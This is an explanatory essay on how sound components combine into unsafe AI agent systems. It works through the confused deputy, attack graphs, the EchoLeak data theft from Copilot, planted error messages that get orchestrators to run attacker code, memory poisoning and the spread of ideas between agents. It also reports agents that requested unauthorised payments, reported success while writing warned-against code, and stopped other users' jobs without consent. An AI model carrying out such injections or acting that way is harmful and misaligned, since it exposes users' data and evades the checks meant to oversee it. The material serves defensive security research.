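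A user who loses a year of mail to a failure complains and stops using the delete tool, whereas an attacker who exploits the same failure keeps quiet and uses it again on someone richer. Users' complaints help the maker fix the weaknesses that ordinary requests trigger. After a few years at a billion requests a day, the remaining weaknesses are likely to be those that ordinary requests don't reach, so a long record without accidents is little evidence of how well the service would withstand an attack.

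The argument from scale does hold for the ambiguous order to clear out old mail. The order is ordinary, so with enough users, the model will eventually misread it and delete mail that someone wanted to keep. The designer of the delete tool should plan for that loss as if an attacker were trying to cause it.

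## How sound parts can make an unsafe whole

The mail assistant's delete tool meets its specification when it deletes every message in the request it receives, and the retriever meets its specification when it finds the passages closest to a query. A tester who checked each component separately might find nothing wrong, even if the assistant leaks a contract or loses a year of mail.

### One secret and two harmless outputs

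A system with only two components can have this problem. Let s be a secret bit, either 0 or 1, and let r be a second bit set by a fair coin toss. One component publishes s ⊕ r, where ⊕ (exclusive-or) gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. The other component publishes r.

| Secret s | Coin toss r | s ⊕ r |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Whether s is 0 or 1, s ⊕ r is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so someone who sees only that output learns nothing about the secret. Someone who sees only r also learns nothing, because the coin toss is independent of s. But anyone who sees both outputs can recover the secret, because r ⊕ r is always 0 and so (s ⊕ r) ⊕ r = s.

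Both components therefore meet the specification "this output reveals nothing about s", yet the system as a whole reveals s. Something similar happens when a company keeps an encrypted backup in public storage and one of its programs writes the key to a public log. Neither the backup nor the key reveals the data on its own, but anyone who has both can decrypt it.

A stronger specification would have caught the problem, but whoever writes it for one component has to know what the other does with r. The component that publishes r would fail a specification that counts r as a secret too, and the other component would fail one that treats r as public, because its output reveals s to anyone who knows r.

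### Connecting secure systems

Researchers who designed computers for military secrets wanted a definition of security under which connecting secure components would always give a secure system. An early candidate was Goguen and Meseguer's *noninterference*. A system has this property if removing all the secret inputs would leave its public outputs unchanged. The definition only works for deterministic systems, where the inputs determine the outputs. Sutherland's *deducibility security* also covers systems that behave partly at random. It requires that whatever a public user sees is consistent with every possible sequence of secret inputs.

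In *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* (1987) and *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988), Daryl McCullough studied what happens to such properties when systems are joined. A later report that McCullough co-wrote, *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), gives an example in which deducibility security fails.

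System A counts the secret messages it sends and receives, and it can send them at any time. At some point it announces "stop" and then publishes whether the count is odd or even. A public user who sees "odd" can't tell whether A received any secret input, because A may have changed the count by sending a message itself. System B works the same way, except that it waits for "stop" to arrive from outside. Each system is secure on its own.

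When A and B are connected, each receives the other's secret messages, and B receives A's "stop". Every message between them adds one to both counts. If they only exchange three messages, both publish "odd". But if a secret user also sends one message to A from outside, A counts four messages and publishes "even", while B counts three and publishes "odd". The public can tell from the disagreement that a secret input arrived. This leak is tiny, but Brackin and colleagues note that a combination of slightly leaky systems can be very leaky.

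Noninterference does compose for the deterministic machines that Goguen and Meseguer considered, so the summary sometimes given of this result, "noninterference does not compose", is too broad. For those machines, noninterference is equivalent to *restrictiveness*, which is preserved however restrictive systems are connected. Restrictiveness requires that a secret input never changes the part of a system's state that affects its later public behaviour. System B is not restrictive, because a secret message that arrives just before "stop" changes what B publishes.

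The proof that restrictiveness composes treats two states of a machine as equivalent if they differ only in secret information. In a restrictive machine, equivalent inputs move equivalent states to equivalent states, and equivalent states can produce equivalent outputs. When a restrictive machine A sends a message to a restrictive machine B, A can send an equivalent message from any equivalent state, which leaves B in an equivalent state too. The same is true when B sends a message to A, so the connected system is also restrictive.

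How the systems are joined also matters. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, compared systems that run side by side, systems in a line where one feeds the next, and systems with feedback. Most of the security properties McLean studied are generally preserved in the first two arrangements but not with feedback. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference composes when there is no feedback, and gave a method for preserving it in systems with feedback.

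An agent system has feedback at almost every step, because the model's output goes to a tool and the tool's result goes back. The output of most language models is also partly random. So the convenient cases, deterministic machines and connections without feedback, seldom apply to agents.

Some other properties do survive every kind of connection. *On the Composition of Secure Systems* (Mantel, 2002) lists restrictiveness, forward correctability and separability. Separability, the easiest to describe, requires that any possible public behaviour could occur alongside any possible secret behaviour. Such a guarantee can rule out functions a system needs. In a mail assistant with this property, a stranger's email could not influence the user's private summary, so the summary would be useless.

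Composition can also improve security. Mantel shows that a whole system can have a security property that nobody has proved for its parts. In the simplest case, the system's secret and public components are not connected. Brackin and colleagues similarly show that a malicious program is harmless inside a restrictive system if it can receive information only from its own level of secrecy or below, and send it only to its own level or above. Designers of AI agents may therefore be able to build a safe system around a model without proving anything about the model itself.

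### The confused deputy

Permissions can combine badly too. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about the computing company Tymshare. Its customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler could write debugging information to any file the user named. It also collected statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to that directory, which also held the company's billing records. One day a user named the billing file as the place for the debugging information, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

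Hardy doesn't mention the user's motive. It could have been fraud, curiosity or a mistake, and the weakness would have been the same.

No component was clearly faulty. Users had good reason to choose where their output went, the compiler wrote where the user asked, and the operating system correctly confirmed that the compiler had permission. The code for writing the output did not change, but Hardy argued that it was correct when first written and became wrong when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission.

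Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and Tymshare, and no way to express which one it was using. Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use a *capability*, a token that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. The user would hand the compiler a capability for the output file. A user without a capability for the billing file couldn't make the compiler write to it just by naming it.

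In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk later developed the first formal definition of a program free from confused deputy attacks.

The mail assistant is in the compiler's position when it reads a stranger's message, but capabilities are harder to apply to it. The compiler's programmers could keep the two files in separate variables and attach a different permission to each, but a language model doesn't separate the user's request from the stranger's message in this way. A capability can limit what the assistant can delete, but it carries no information about whose words led to the attempted deletion. Some newer designs address this by keeping outside text away from the part of the system that chooses actions.

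### Chains and composites

*Chains and Composites*, part of MITRE's CWE catalogue of weaknesses, defines a *chain* as a sequence in which one weakness creates the conditions for another. In a common example, a program calculates how much memory it needs, but the result is too large for the variable that stores it and wraps round to a small number. The program then reserves too little memory and writes past the end of it. The catalogue calls the arithmetic error "primary" and the memory overflow "resultant".

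A *composite* is a set of weaknesses that create a vulnerability only when all of them are present at the same time. For example, an attacker can mislead some programs with a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another file. The attack works if the program uses predictable file names, its permissions are too loose, and the attacker has time to swap a file for a link after the program checks the file but before it uses it. According to CWE's glossary, removing any one of the weaknesses eliminates or sharply reduces the risk.

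The catalogue lists confused deputies as CWE-441, "Unintended Proxy or Intermediary", which is a component of two of the catalogue's four composites. One of these composites is cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious web page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. The browser is the deputy because the site accepts the request on the visitor's authority.

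Vanna is a software library that lets people query a database in ordinary language. After answering a question, it asked a language model to write Python code for a chart, then ran that code. A specially written question could make the model produce different code, and running it could give an attacker control of the server. JFrog, the security company that reported the flaw (CVE-2024-5565), describes it in *When Prompts Go Rogue*.

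MITRE describes it as a chain from CWE-1427, the failure to keep outside text separate from the developer's instructions, to CWE-94, the failure to control the code a program generates. But the official record, NVD's *CVE-2024-5565* (2024), lists only CWE-94. Another researcher, Tong Liu, found the flaw independently. A second record, OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-5826* (2024), seems to describe the same problem and gives the root cause as the lack of a sandbox, a closed environment where code can run without reaching the rest of the machine.

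All these descriptions can be correct, since they concern different points in the chain. The catalogue's editors note that two automatic scanners can disagree for the same reason, with one reporting the primary weakness and the other the resultant one. For a developer choosing a repair, the missing sandbox is probably the most useful description. A sandbox would also contain the damage if the model mistakenly wrote harmful code in answer to an innocent question, while better prompt handling would not.

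As of October 2026, the catalogue's list of chains has little on AI. It omits CWE-1427, although MITRE describes two real flaws, including Vanna's, as chains that begin with that weakness.

### An attack graph for the mail assistant

Real systems usually have several chains that share some of their links. An *attack graph* shows them together. Dehghantanha uses one in which the points are stages or states of an agent system and the arrows show how one compromise leads to the next, with a note of the technique and the conditions that each arrow needs. For the mail assistant, a list of conditions is enough:

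- **A**: the model reads mail from strangers.
- **B**: the model obeys instructions in that mail.
- **C**: the assistant can read the user's files.
- **D**: there is a channel through which data can leave.
- **E**: the assistant has the right to delete mail permanently.
- **F**: the user gives an ambiguous order and the model acts on it without asking.

A thief can steal the contract if A, B, C and D all hold. A stranger can delete the user's mail if A, B and E hold. The user can lose the same mail by accident if E and F hold. No condition is common to all three harms, so no single repair can prevent them all.

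| Condition removed | Theft of the contract | Deliberate deletion | Accidental deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | Blocked | Blocked | Still possible |
| C or D | Blocked | Still possible | Still possible |
| E | Still possible | Blocked | Blocked |
| F | Still possible | Still possible | Blocked |

A *cut set* is a set of conditions whose removal blocks every path. It is minimal if each of its members is needed. The minimal cut sets for the assistant can be found by starting with the accident, which has only two conditions:

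1. Blocking the accident requires removing E or F.
2. Removing E also blocks the deliberate deletion. Only the theft remains, and removing any one of A, B, C or D blocks it. This gives four sets: {E, A}, {E, B}, {E, C} and {E, D}.
3. If E stays, F has to go. The deliberate deletion is then still possible, and the only ways left to block it are to remove A or B. Either one blocks the theft as well. This gives two more sets: {F, A} and {F, B}.

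There are no others, so any set of repairs that blocks all three paths must include one of these six pairs.

Fixing B alone would prevent the theft and the deliberate deletion, but the user who typed "Clear out last year's mail" would still lose the mail.

The six pairs are equally good in logic but not in practice. Removing A leaves an assistant that doesn't read mail from strangers, and few people would want one. Nobody knows how to remove B completely. Removing F requires a model that recognises every ambiguous order. E and D are easier to remove, because ordinary software can keep deleted mail in a bin for thirty days and hold outgoing messages until the user approves them.

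Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, reaches a similar conclusion about a much larger scenario, in which a hidden rule lies dormant in many agents until a trigger makes them delete everything they can reach. Every path to that outcome requires the same six conditions, so removing any one of them prevents it. Matsuoka notes that removing some of them depends on judging what a text means or where it came from, which may never be fully reliable, while software outside the model can enforce limits on what an agent is allowed to do. A list of permissions that the model itself interprets doesn't count as such a limit.

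#### What the graph can miss

A cut set is only sure to block the paths that somebody thought of. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send the contract to Anna, and it picks the wrong Anna from the address book. This accidental leak needs C, D and a new condition, G, which is that the assistant chooses the wrong recipient. Of the six pairs, only {E, C} and {E, D} block this path. The other four leave the assistant's access to files and its outward channel in place, because they were chosen on the assumption that only an attacker would misuse them.

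The graph also treats each condition as either present or absent. But B might hold for one malicious message in a thousand, and reducing that to one in a million would be valuable even though it wouldn't change the graph. Matsuoka warns that separate evidence for each step in a path doesn't show that anyone has carried out the whole sequence, or that a step works as often when it follows the others.

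### EchoLeak

With EchoLeak, researchers did carry out the whole sequence on a real product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their email, files and chat history. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data from Copilot by sending an employee one email. The employee only had to ask Copilot a later question that led it to retrieve that email. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May and disclosed it in June as CVE-2025-32711. There is no evidence that anyone used it against a customer.

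*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) distinguishes the attacker's goal from the flaws that made the attack possible. The attacker wanted to obtain sensitive information from the organisation's files or messages, and the flaws were spread over at least seven components.

| Component | Its job | What it contributed to the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever | Find material relevant to a question | Placed a stranger's email beside internal documents |
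| Injection classifier | Block messages that try to instruct the AI | Passed an email whose instructions seemed to be for its human reader |
| Language model | Answer from the material it receives | Followed the email and put private data into a web address |
| Link filter | Remove links to outside sites | Missed a less common way of writing them |
| Browser | Load the images in an answer | Contacted the address without a click |
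| Content security policy | Allow images only from approved domains | Allowed a domain belonging to Microsoft Teams |
| Teams preview service | Fetch content from a given address | Passed the request, with the data in it, to the attacker's server |

EchoLeak is only partly a case of sound components combining unsafely. The classifier and the link filter failed, and Microsoft presumably never wanted the model to follow strangers' instructions. The other four components worked much as their designers intended, and the policy and the preview service show most clearly how such components can be unsafe together. Approving the Teams domain was safe as long as nothing on it forwarded requests elsewhere, but the preview service did. That forwarding would have been harmless if the policy had not treated the domain as a guarantee of where data would end up.

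All four conditions for the theft of the contract were present, but D, the outward channel, would have been easy to overlook because it was in the way the browser displayed Copilot's answers. Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot couldn't send email on its own, so a designer who checked its list of tools might have concluded that it had no such channel.

There was also more than one such channel. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes earlier versions of the attack in which the user had to click a link or accept an invitation to a website. Closing the Teams route would have stopped only the version that needed no click. D is therefore a group of alternative channels, and a defender has to close all of them to remove it.

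Ravia calls the central problem an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. Ravia compares this to a program with few privileges getting a more privileged program to open protected files on its behalf, which is Hardy's confused deputy problem.

This combination had appeared before EchoLeak. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in the same product that a researcher found in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. That attack also began with an email that injected instructions. Copilot then automatically searched the user's inbox and hid what it found in a link. The main difference from EchoLeak is that the user had to click the link. Reddy and Gujral's statement that such attacks were "largely considered theoretical" before EchoLeak therefore seems too strong. Another record, STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026), appeared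 in March 2026 with the same one-sentence description as EchoLeak's. The match suggests that repairing one path had not removed the underlying conditions, though it doesn't prove that the mechanism was the same.

EchoLeak's official record lists only one type of weakness for all seven components. The copy in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) gives CWE-74, a general entry for injection, while an older copy, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), gives the narrower CWE-77. Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the rating in the US vulnerability database is 7.5. Most of the difference arises because Microsoft scored the flaw as affecting more than the component that contains it, while the database lists it as confined to that component. Microsoft's score looks more reasonable, since seven components were involved.

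### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Few developers will draw a graph for every agent they build, so some security specialists have proposed simple rules about which abilities not to combine. Willison (2025) calls one such combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. A system with all three is open to the kind of data theft that EchoLeak made possible in Copilot, and the remedy is to remove at least one.

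The trifecta consists of A, C and D in the graph. It leaves out B on the assumption that a model could obey a malicious instruction at any time. That assumption is sensible for a safety rule, and it lets a developer apply the rule by checking what the system can reach, without measuring how well the model resists attacks.

The trifecta, however, covers only theft, not destruction. If the mail assistant could no longer send data out but could still delete mail, it would satisfy the rule, yet a stranger could use it to erase a year of mail.

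Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in October 2025, covers more cases. Under this rule, an agent should have at most two of three properties within one session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate with the outside. An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval. The mail assistant has all three even without an outward channel, because deleting mail changes something, so the rule would require somebody to approve the deletion.

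An agent with only two of Meta's properties can still cause harm. Suppose a shop uses an agent to answer its public reviews. The agent reads what strangers write and posts replies in the shop's name, but has no access to private data or other systems. It satisfies the Rule of Two, yet a stranger might be able to make it insult customers or promise refunds the shop never offered.

The accidental deletion shows a more basic limit. An agent that reads only its owner's instructions and can delete the owner's data has two of Meta's properties, so it too satisfies Meta's rule. It also satisfies the trifecta rule, because no malicious text reaches it. But the accident requires only E and F. Both rules are about attackers, so a developer who treated either as a complete safety check would have no reason to add a confirmation step or a bin for deleted mail.

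It can also be hard to tell whether a system has one of the properties. EchoLeak shows how easily a developer could overlook an outward channel. Untrusted text is just as hard to rule out, because it can also reach the model through saved attachments and the agent's own notes.

Another difficulty is that useful assistants tend to need every capability on the list. A mail assistant is of little use if it can't read strangers' mail, see the user's files or send a reply. Meta's answer is human supervision, which works only if the person reads what they approve. Somebody who has approved two hundred harmless messages may not look closely at the next one. Asking for approval less often, and only for actions that are hard to undo, would probably work better.

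Even so, the rules are useful because they focus on things a developer can control. A developer who follows the trifecta rule has to remove A, C or D. If they also remove E by making deletions reversible, they have removed one of the six pairs that block all three original paths. Removing C or D would also protect against the wrong Anna.

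## Weaknesses between agents and across time

People usually apply Willison's trifecta rule and Meta's Rule of Two to one agent at a time. Suppose the maker of the mail assistant splits it into two agents to comply. A reading agent handles strangers' mail but can't open the user's files or send anything out. A sending agent can open files and send replies but never sees incoming mail. Each agent satisfies both rules, but the reading agent has to tell the sending agent what the mail is about. If a stranger's email claims that the user's lawyer needs the contract by noon, and the reading agent repeats this in its summary, the sending agent may send the contract to the stranger.

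Memory can separate the same conditions in time. For example, one session may read strangers' mail and save notes, and a later session may rely on those notes while it opens files and sends replies. The later session may then have the full trifecta even though it reads no mail, because the notes can contain a stranger's words.

A conventional component usually returns output in a fixed format, such as a list of file names. An agent returns sentences, which may contain a fact, a guess, a mistake or an instruction, and the receiving agent has to work out which. Researchers have tested exchanges between agents less than agents working alone. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) closely examined 22 studies that had released code or other materials, and most of the evidence came from single agents.

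### Claims about roles and permissions

An agent in a team often acts because another agent has told it that somebody gave permission. This can go wrong in four steps:

1. An agent writes that the finance department has approved a payment.
2. The connection delivers the sentence without establishing who wrote it or whether the writer may approve payments.
3. The receiving agent treats the sentence as an approval and asks the payment tool to pay.
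4. The tool pays, because the receiving agent has permission to use it.

An agent in the system may be an impostor. Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper from April 2025, gives the example of an attacker who adds an agent called "security_agent" to a system that already has one. Work meant for the original then goes to the impostor.

In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) separate three questions that step 3 treats as one: who can deliver a message, who can authorise an action, and who can ask a tool to perform it. In one experiment, they gave models 48 tasks in which an action such as a reimbursement came with an invalid proof of authorisation. When the action wasn't justified, Llama 4 Maverick still requested it in 54.2% of trials and Nemotron 3 Super in 52.1%. GPT-5.4 did so in 0.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 never did.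 The tool carried out none of these requests, because the researchers had built it to check each proof and reject invalid ones. The request rates are more informative, since a tool without that check would have carried the requests out.

The check doesn't establish that a properly signed claim is true. Zhu and colleagues define an action's *authority cut* as the smallest number of approvers whose signatures are enough to authorise it. The cut is one if a single approver can authorise the action, and two if any two of three approvers must sign. An attacker who compromises that many approvers can get a valid proof for a false claim, and the tool will accept it.

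This scheme accounts poorly for honest mistakes because it assumes that uncompromised approvers don't sign false claims. A manager who misreads a ledger can sign one in good faith. Requiring two signatures would still help, because two people would have to make the mistake, but it would help less if both relied on the same wrong summary.

An agent that passes on an approval can also change it by accident. For example, "finance has the request" can become "finance has dealt with the request". When Zhu and colleagues kept the final wording fixed, none of their 27 comparisons between message routes reached their threshold of a ten-percentage-point difference. When agents along the route could rewrite the message, ten of 27 did, although no effect recurred in three of the four models.

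Part of the weakness is that the receiving model may take confident wording as evidence of authority. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026) describes models that correctly refused to accept a person's unsupported claim to be their developer, but later declared the same person verified when the only new evidence was more text from the same conversation. The declaration alone gave the person no new powers, and would do so only if the application treated it as proof of identity.

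The rest of the weakness is in the connection, and a better model can't repair it. *SudoBench* (2026) includes pairs of cases in which an agent reads the same document and is asked to complete its action items. The agent should comply when the system reports an authenticated author and refuse when it reports an unauthenticated one. Since the document is the same in both cases, a model can't distinguish them unless the system identifies the author.

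### Reports that become instructions

Many multi-agent systems have an *orchestrator*, an agent that assigns tasks to other agents and uses their reports to decide what to do next. If one agent can't open a file, the orchestrator may have another try a different way.

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) exploited this flexibility in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* by planting false error messages in web pages and files. One agent read and reported the message, the orchestrator adopted the suggested fix, and another agent carried out the fix by running the attacker's code. The first agent had accurately reported what it found, and the last had done the task it was given.

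The researchers tested three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, with two OpenAI models and two Google models from 2024. They ran each combination of system, model and wording ten times. In the main test, the attacker tried to gain remote control of the user's machine. Attacks through a web page succeeded 45 to 64% of the time, depending on how the system was organised, while three older prompt injection templates succeeded at most 1% of the time. These averages are approximate. For one AutoGen arrangement, the simple mean of the four models' rates would be about 77%, not the published 58%.

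GPT-4o never ran malicious code when the user directly asked it to, but systems built on it did in 58 to 90% of the web attacks.

This is still prompt injection under the usual broad definition, although Triedman and colleagues present it as a different threat. It is new in that the agent that acts on the attacker's text may never have seen the page it came from. The comparison with older templates shows less than it seems to, since a template written for these systems might have done much better. The percentages are mainly of historical interest because the models are so old, but current systems still use orchestrators that act on reports.

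Some failures happened even though an agent had recognised the danger. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent wrote warnings beside the malicious code but reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered it to run the code. In an AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the file-reading agent wrote some instead. It added a comment not to execute the code, but a third agent did.

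The orchestrator has the familiar weakness of not keeping instructions apart from data. Its connection to other agents adds another, because their reports can include outside text without marking its source. Agents' warnings can also get lost before they reach the orchestrator. A developer could address the unmarked text and the lost warnings by giving reports separate fields for the agent's own findings, quoted outside text and safety concerns, and by having ordinary software stop the run whenever the safety field isn't empty.

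An honest error could also take this route. Suppose a backup program wrongly reports that a folder is corrupt and recommends deleting it. The agent that reads the report passes the recommendation on, the orchestrator turns it into a task, and another agent deletes the folder. Triedman and colleagues observed a case partway between an accident and an attack. They asked an AutoGen system to describe a harmless file. After finishing, it explored the rest of the directory, found one of their attack files and ran it, although nobody had directed it to that file.

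### Memory and delayed effects

*Memory poisoning* means getting false or malicious content into an agent's memory so that it influences what the agent does later. Microsoft explains in its guidance that an assistant may treat such content as the user's own preferences.

The attack succeeds only if the assistant stores the content and a later session, possibly weeks afterward, retrieves it and acts on it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) points out that well-known tests of prompt injection look for an effect only within the same session, so they would record no harm from a message that only caused the assistant to store content for later.

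Microsoft's white paper includes a case study of an email assistant much like the one in the running example. The assistant used GPT-4o, had separate memory stores for facts, past events and procedures, and decided for itself what to remember. The attacker wanted copies of correspondence about the company's internal code. The researchers first sent an email with an instruction to forward such correspondence to the attacker, then sent 30 ordinary emails, ten of which concerned code and called for a reply.

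The attack worked on four of those ten emails. In the other six cases, the assistant replied without consulting its memory. The researchers then changed its standing instructions to encourage it to search its memory before answering and to save relevant new information, and the success rate rose to over 80%. Ten emails are too few for a precise estimate (four successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%), but the explanation for the increase is convincing. The assistant's failure to check its memory had been protecting the user, and a developer who wanted a more reliable assistant might have changed the instructions in the same way.

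The assistant continued to handle unrelated mail correctly, so the user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

In this case the assistant's search worked properly, since it found a relevant note. One weakness was in the component that writes to memory, which stored a stranger's instruction. Another was in the connection between sessions, because the note didn't carry reliable information about who had supplied it. Microsoft recommends requiring outside authentication or validation for every memory update, and checking retrieved memories before they influence an action. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) describes audit events, added later, that record when memory changes. Without such a record, an investigator might see only that the assistant had followed its own notes.

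An assistant can save a bad note without an attacker's involvement. A user might tell it, "You can delete things without asking today", and the assistant might save the permission without the word "today". Or it might record the wrong Anna's address as the lawyer's, which would misdirect every later message to the lawyer instead of just one. *The Troy Moment* (2026) cites research by Cerruti and colleagues showing that agents may later act on false permissions in memory as if they were legitimate, and a permission saved without its time limit would have the same effect.

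Deleting the original note may not remove its content from the agent's memory. *MemoryDojo* (2026) distinguishes *persistence*, where a later session retrieves the original entry, from *propagation*, where the agent has written the content into new entries after acting on it. If the assistant forwards a message to the wrong address for Anna and then notes that Anna received it, the new note still makes that address look right after someone corrects the original.

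### Spread from one agent to another

A false note can also spread to other agents' memories. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah et al., 2026) measured how well ideas spread when they include an urge to pass them on. In one experiment, six agents shared a coding project. The researchers instructed one to promote an idea that another model had refined over many rounds to spread better. They counted another agent as infected if its memory file clearly advocated the idea at the end.

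The idea that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless ideas, such as devotion to whales, spread more easily. When the first agent could reach only one other agent, the idea usually went no further. A brief warning in the agents' standing instructions almost entirely stopped such ideas from spreading.

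A second experiment used pairs of agents that met briefly and then lost everything except their files. If each infected agent meets k others and passes an idea on with probability p at each meeting, it infects pk others on average. The idea keeps spreading if pk is greater than 1, so when p is 20%, each infected agent has to meet more than five others.

Some ideas changed as they spread. One began as a belief in American technological dominance and, several agents later, had become a remark about depending on a certain kind of computer hardware. The share of agents that passed something on didn't fall as the original idea faded, so an attacker's goal can disappear while text keeps spreading from agent to agent through the same weakness. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) also allows for the opposite case by counting agents that retain the attacker's goal separately from those that also retain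 enough of the method to spread it.

It is harder to measure whether honest errors spread in the same way. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) calibrated a model of spread by giving agents a meaningless random codeword and counting how many repeated it. The same model could also fit the broad pattern in records of real attacks. This suggests that who reads whose messages affects how a message spreads, whatever its purpose. The evidence is limited because repeating a meaningless word is much easier than adopting a false belief and acting on it.

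Repetition can make an error look better supported than it is. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes how an unsupported claim can become a false consensus as more agents endorse it. If one agent invents the lawyer's address and two others copy it, a fourth agent that takes a majority vote will count three votes for that address, even though all three come from the same invention.

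### Checks that each agent leaves to another

A team of agents can also cause harm when every message is accurate, because each agent does its own part and none checks the whole. Social psychologists call a similar pattern in people *diffusion of responsibility*, in which a bystander is less likely to help when others are present.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below about $1,000 per patient.

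The program could not both catch 95% of sepsis cases and meet its cost target. The test had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27, and even a perfect program would then have an average cost of $1,445. The agents had to choose how much safety to give up. Teams running Claude Mythos Preview caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, and five points or less for two less capable models. The models ranked differently on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, where Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points.

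To find out why, the researchers had another model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, discovered that it would harm patients and tried to fix it. They calculated how much of each arrangement's advantage over the ordinary team remained after controlling for those three behaviours. The single agent's advantage, averaged over the models, fell from 24.1 points to 3.9, so the behaviours accounted for 84% of it.

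| Arrangement | Advantage over the ordinary team (points) | Share the three behaviours account for |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the programmers, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. The document stated what the finished system had to achieve, and apparently worked by making individual decisions more cautious. The combination was the most reliable remedy in both tasks. The group chat's advantage was not statistically significant.

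Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were told to consider safety. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the whole system didn't reliably close it either. Diffusion of responsibility would predict this, because when eight agents share a duty, each can leave it to the other seven.

The 84% figure needs some caution. Teams were not randomly assigned to test or skip testing, so something else may explain both the missing tests and the unsafe programs. The model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, though it had to support its labels with quotations. In the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

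The single agents and the teams used the same models, so the gap must have come from how the work was divided. Srinivasan and colleagues note that staying within an assigned task is often sensible, because an agent that makes changes outside its task can also be dangerous. A programming agent that finished its own module may have fully met its specification, but no agent had a specification for the whole project and the authority to enforce it.

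These failures involved no attacker and broke no access rules. But a stranger could benefit from a similar gap in the mail assistant if the reading agent left screening suspicious requests to the sending agent, and the sending agent acted as though the reading agent had already screened them.

### Agents that serve different people

Unlike the programmers in those teams, who had a common aim, the agents in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) each served a different person while competing for something they had to share. The study compared teams of these agents with a single coordinator that served everyone, across 77 scenarios.

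In one setting, agents shared a budget for running jobs overnight. The coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result with Claude Opus 5, while a team whose agents could message each other achieved 30%. Many agents never acted. With GPT-5.6-sol, the share that acted fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen. Adding a team leader improved results at every team size, which is consistent with no agent having taken responsibility for setting priorities.

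The platform also let one person's agent stop or cut back another person's jobs. GPT and Qwen agents did this without the other agent's consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually had better total results, so a designer who looked only at the total might not notice that the platform lacked a permission check.

In another setting, the weakness lay almost entirely in the connection between agents. Agents were placing a group order or booking, and one person had made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. That person's agent sent the request to the agent placing the order in 94 to 99% of completed runs. But the second agent could place the order before reading its latest messages, so the request was in the text it was working from in only 47 to 67% of those runs. When the request was missing from that text, the final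 order met it much less often.

Paliskara and colleagues then reran cases in which Claude teams had failed. With no changes, the teams succeeded in 45.5% of reruns with Opus 5 and 30.3% with Sonnet 5. Letting only a leader place the order made almost no difference. A software check that blocked the order until the agent had read all its messages raised the rates to 73.1% and 62.3%.

In a third setting, a fully booked clinic with urgent patients, it was enough to give the agents better instructions: insist on a same-day appointment, act on information even if it came from someone other than the patient, and book before ending the call. With Opus 5, the share of cases with a good outcome rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%, so much of the weakness was in how individual agents behaved. The clinic and group order problems could both be described as "poor coordination", but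 new instructions repaired the clinic problem, while a check in the platform helped with the group order.

### Old problems and a new one

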